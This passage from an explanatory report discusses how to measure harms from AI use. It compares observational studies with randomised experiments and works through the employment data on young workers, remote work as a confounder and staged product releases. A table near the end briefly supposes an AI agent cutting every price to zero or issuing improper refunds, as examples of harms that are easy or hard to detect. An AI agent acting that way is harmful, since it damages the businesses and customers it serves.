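The dispute over young workers' jobs is harder to settle, because researchers can't make some clinics or firms wait for AI to serve as a comparison group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from the company ADP to study workers aged 22 to 25. It reported that their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms.

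In 2026 economists were still arguing over whether AI or remote work explained the fall. Jobs done at a computer tend to be both exposed to AI and easy to do from home, and a firm whose staff work from home may find beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the pattern did not depend on occupations suited to remote work. This is evidence against remote work being the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it.

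When nobody knows how long a cause takes to act, its date is weak evidence of whether it is responsible. Remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but if firms took two years to notice that they were training beginners badly, remote work could also have produced a fall that started in late 2022.

Economists can still compare jobs that are exposed to AI or suited to remote work but not both, though such jobs are scarce. If the two traits correlated at 0.8 across occupations, separating their effects would take about 2.8 times as much data as if they were unrelated. Every occupation also has access to AI, so none can serve as a control group. Exposure scores estimate how much of a job AI could do, but firms may use AI heavily or not at all in jobs with the same score.

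### The case for observation and the case against it

Researchers who favour observation can point out that experiments end too early to detect the slowest harms. No one randomly assigned people to smoke for 30 years, yet the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is overwhelming. If a harm takes ten years to appear, even a biased ten-year observational study might reveal more about it than a perfect four-week trial.

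A biased estimate can also be good enough for a decision. Staff from two platforms told the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues said their surrogates, built from observational data, usually led to the same launch decisions as long-term results. But most participants expected such estimates to be biased, and the workshop noted that their margins of error are often too narrow because they leave out the risk of a hidden cause.

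Researchers who insist on experiments have the better record in direct tests. Skilled analysts studying Pandora and Facebook had more data than almost any outsider could get, yet their observational estimates were often wrong by a factor of several, and they could not have known this without the experiments. AI use resembles these cases because people who choose to use a chatbot differ from people who don't. The smoking example also supports the case for experiments, since a tenfold increase in risk is large enough to be convincing despite doubts about bias. For a harm that raises a common risk by a tenth, a larger observational study would mostly make a biased estimate more precise.

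### When observation is enough

| Condition | Case in which it holds | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can recognise the harm in one record | An agent cuts every price to zero | Each improper refund looks reasonable |
| The effect is much larger than the likely bias | A risk five times as high | A risk 1.2 times as high |
| Records show why each person got the system | A bidding system that stores every bid | People who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely |
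| A similar group goes without the system for as long as the harm takes | Colleges still waiting for Facebook | An update that reaches everyone overnight |
| Effects stay within the groups compared | Whole colleges or towns | Agencies that hire from the same pool |

If people can recognise the harm in a single record, an observational study doesn't need a comparison group. Otherwise, it needs a similar group without the system, and the system's effects must not spread between the groups. The effect must also be large, or there must be good records of how people came to use the system.

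When everyone uses a system, researchers have no group without it for comparison. Gordon and colleagues found that their methods did worse in campaigns that reached a larger share of the target audience, probably because fewer unexposed people were left to compare. They describe an earlier advertising study in which 95% of American traffic saw the advert, so the researchers had to compare Americans with people abroad. Once nearly everyone uses AI at work, the remaining non-users will be unusual people in unusual jobs. Researchers could still compare heavy users with light ones, but people choose how heavily to use AI, so the two groups may differ in other ways. They could also compare the present with the past, if somebody collected the data at the time.

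A developer can avoid much of this by building random variation into a release. Suppose it sends a random half of its customers an invitation to a new AI companion. If 60% of those invited use it, compared with 20% of the rest, and the invited group ends the year 0.04 standard deviations lonelier, then the effect of using it is

0.04 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.10 standard deviations.

Nobody has to be barred from the product, and people who choose it for their own reasons no longer distort the result. Goli and colleagues used the same calculation because Pandora sometimes had no advert to fill a slot, so listeners did not always hear the number of adverts assigned to them.

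The calculation assumes that the invitation affects loneliness only by getting people to use the companion. It also needs a sample 1 ÷ 0.4², or about six, times as large, because only 40% of the invited group changed what they did. The year-long trial sketched earlier would grow from 1,600 people per group to 10,000, which is a small number for a large AI company.

For harms that spread between people, the developer could randomise the order in which whole towns or firms get the product. This would provide the comparison that Facebook's release to colleges allowed by accident, without the doubt that arises because elite colleges got Facebook first. The start dates should be far enough apart for a slow harm to appear in the early towns or firms before the late ones get the product.

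If the developer hides the random assignment from its analysts until they have committed to an answer, it can check their observational estimates against the same data, much as Huang and colleagues checked their forecasts on WeChat. It also has to keep a record of who got the product, when, and why. Without that record, an analyst looking back three years later could not tell a randomised release from one in which the most eager customers got the product first.
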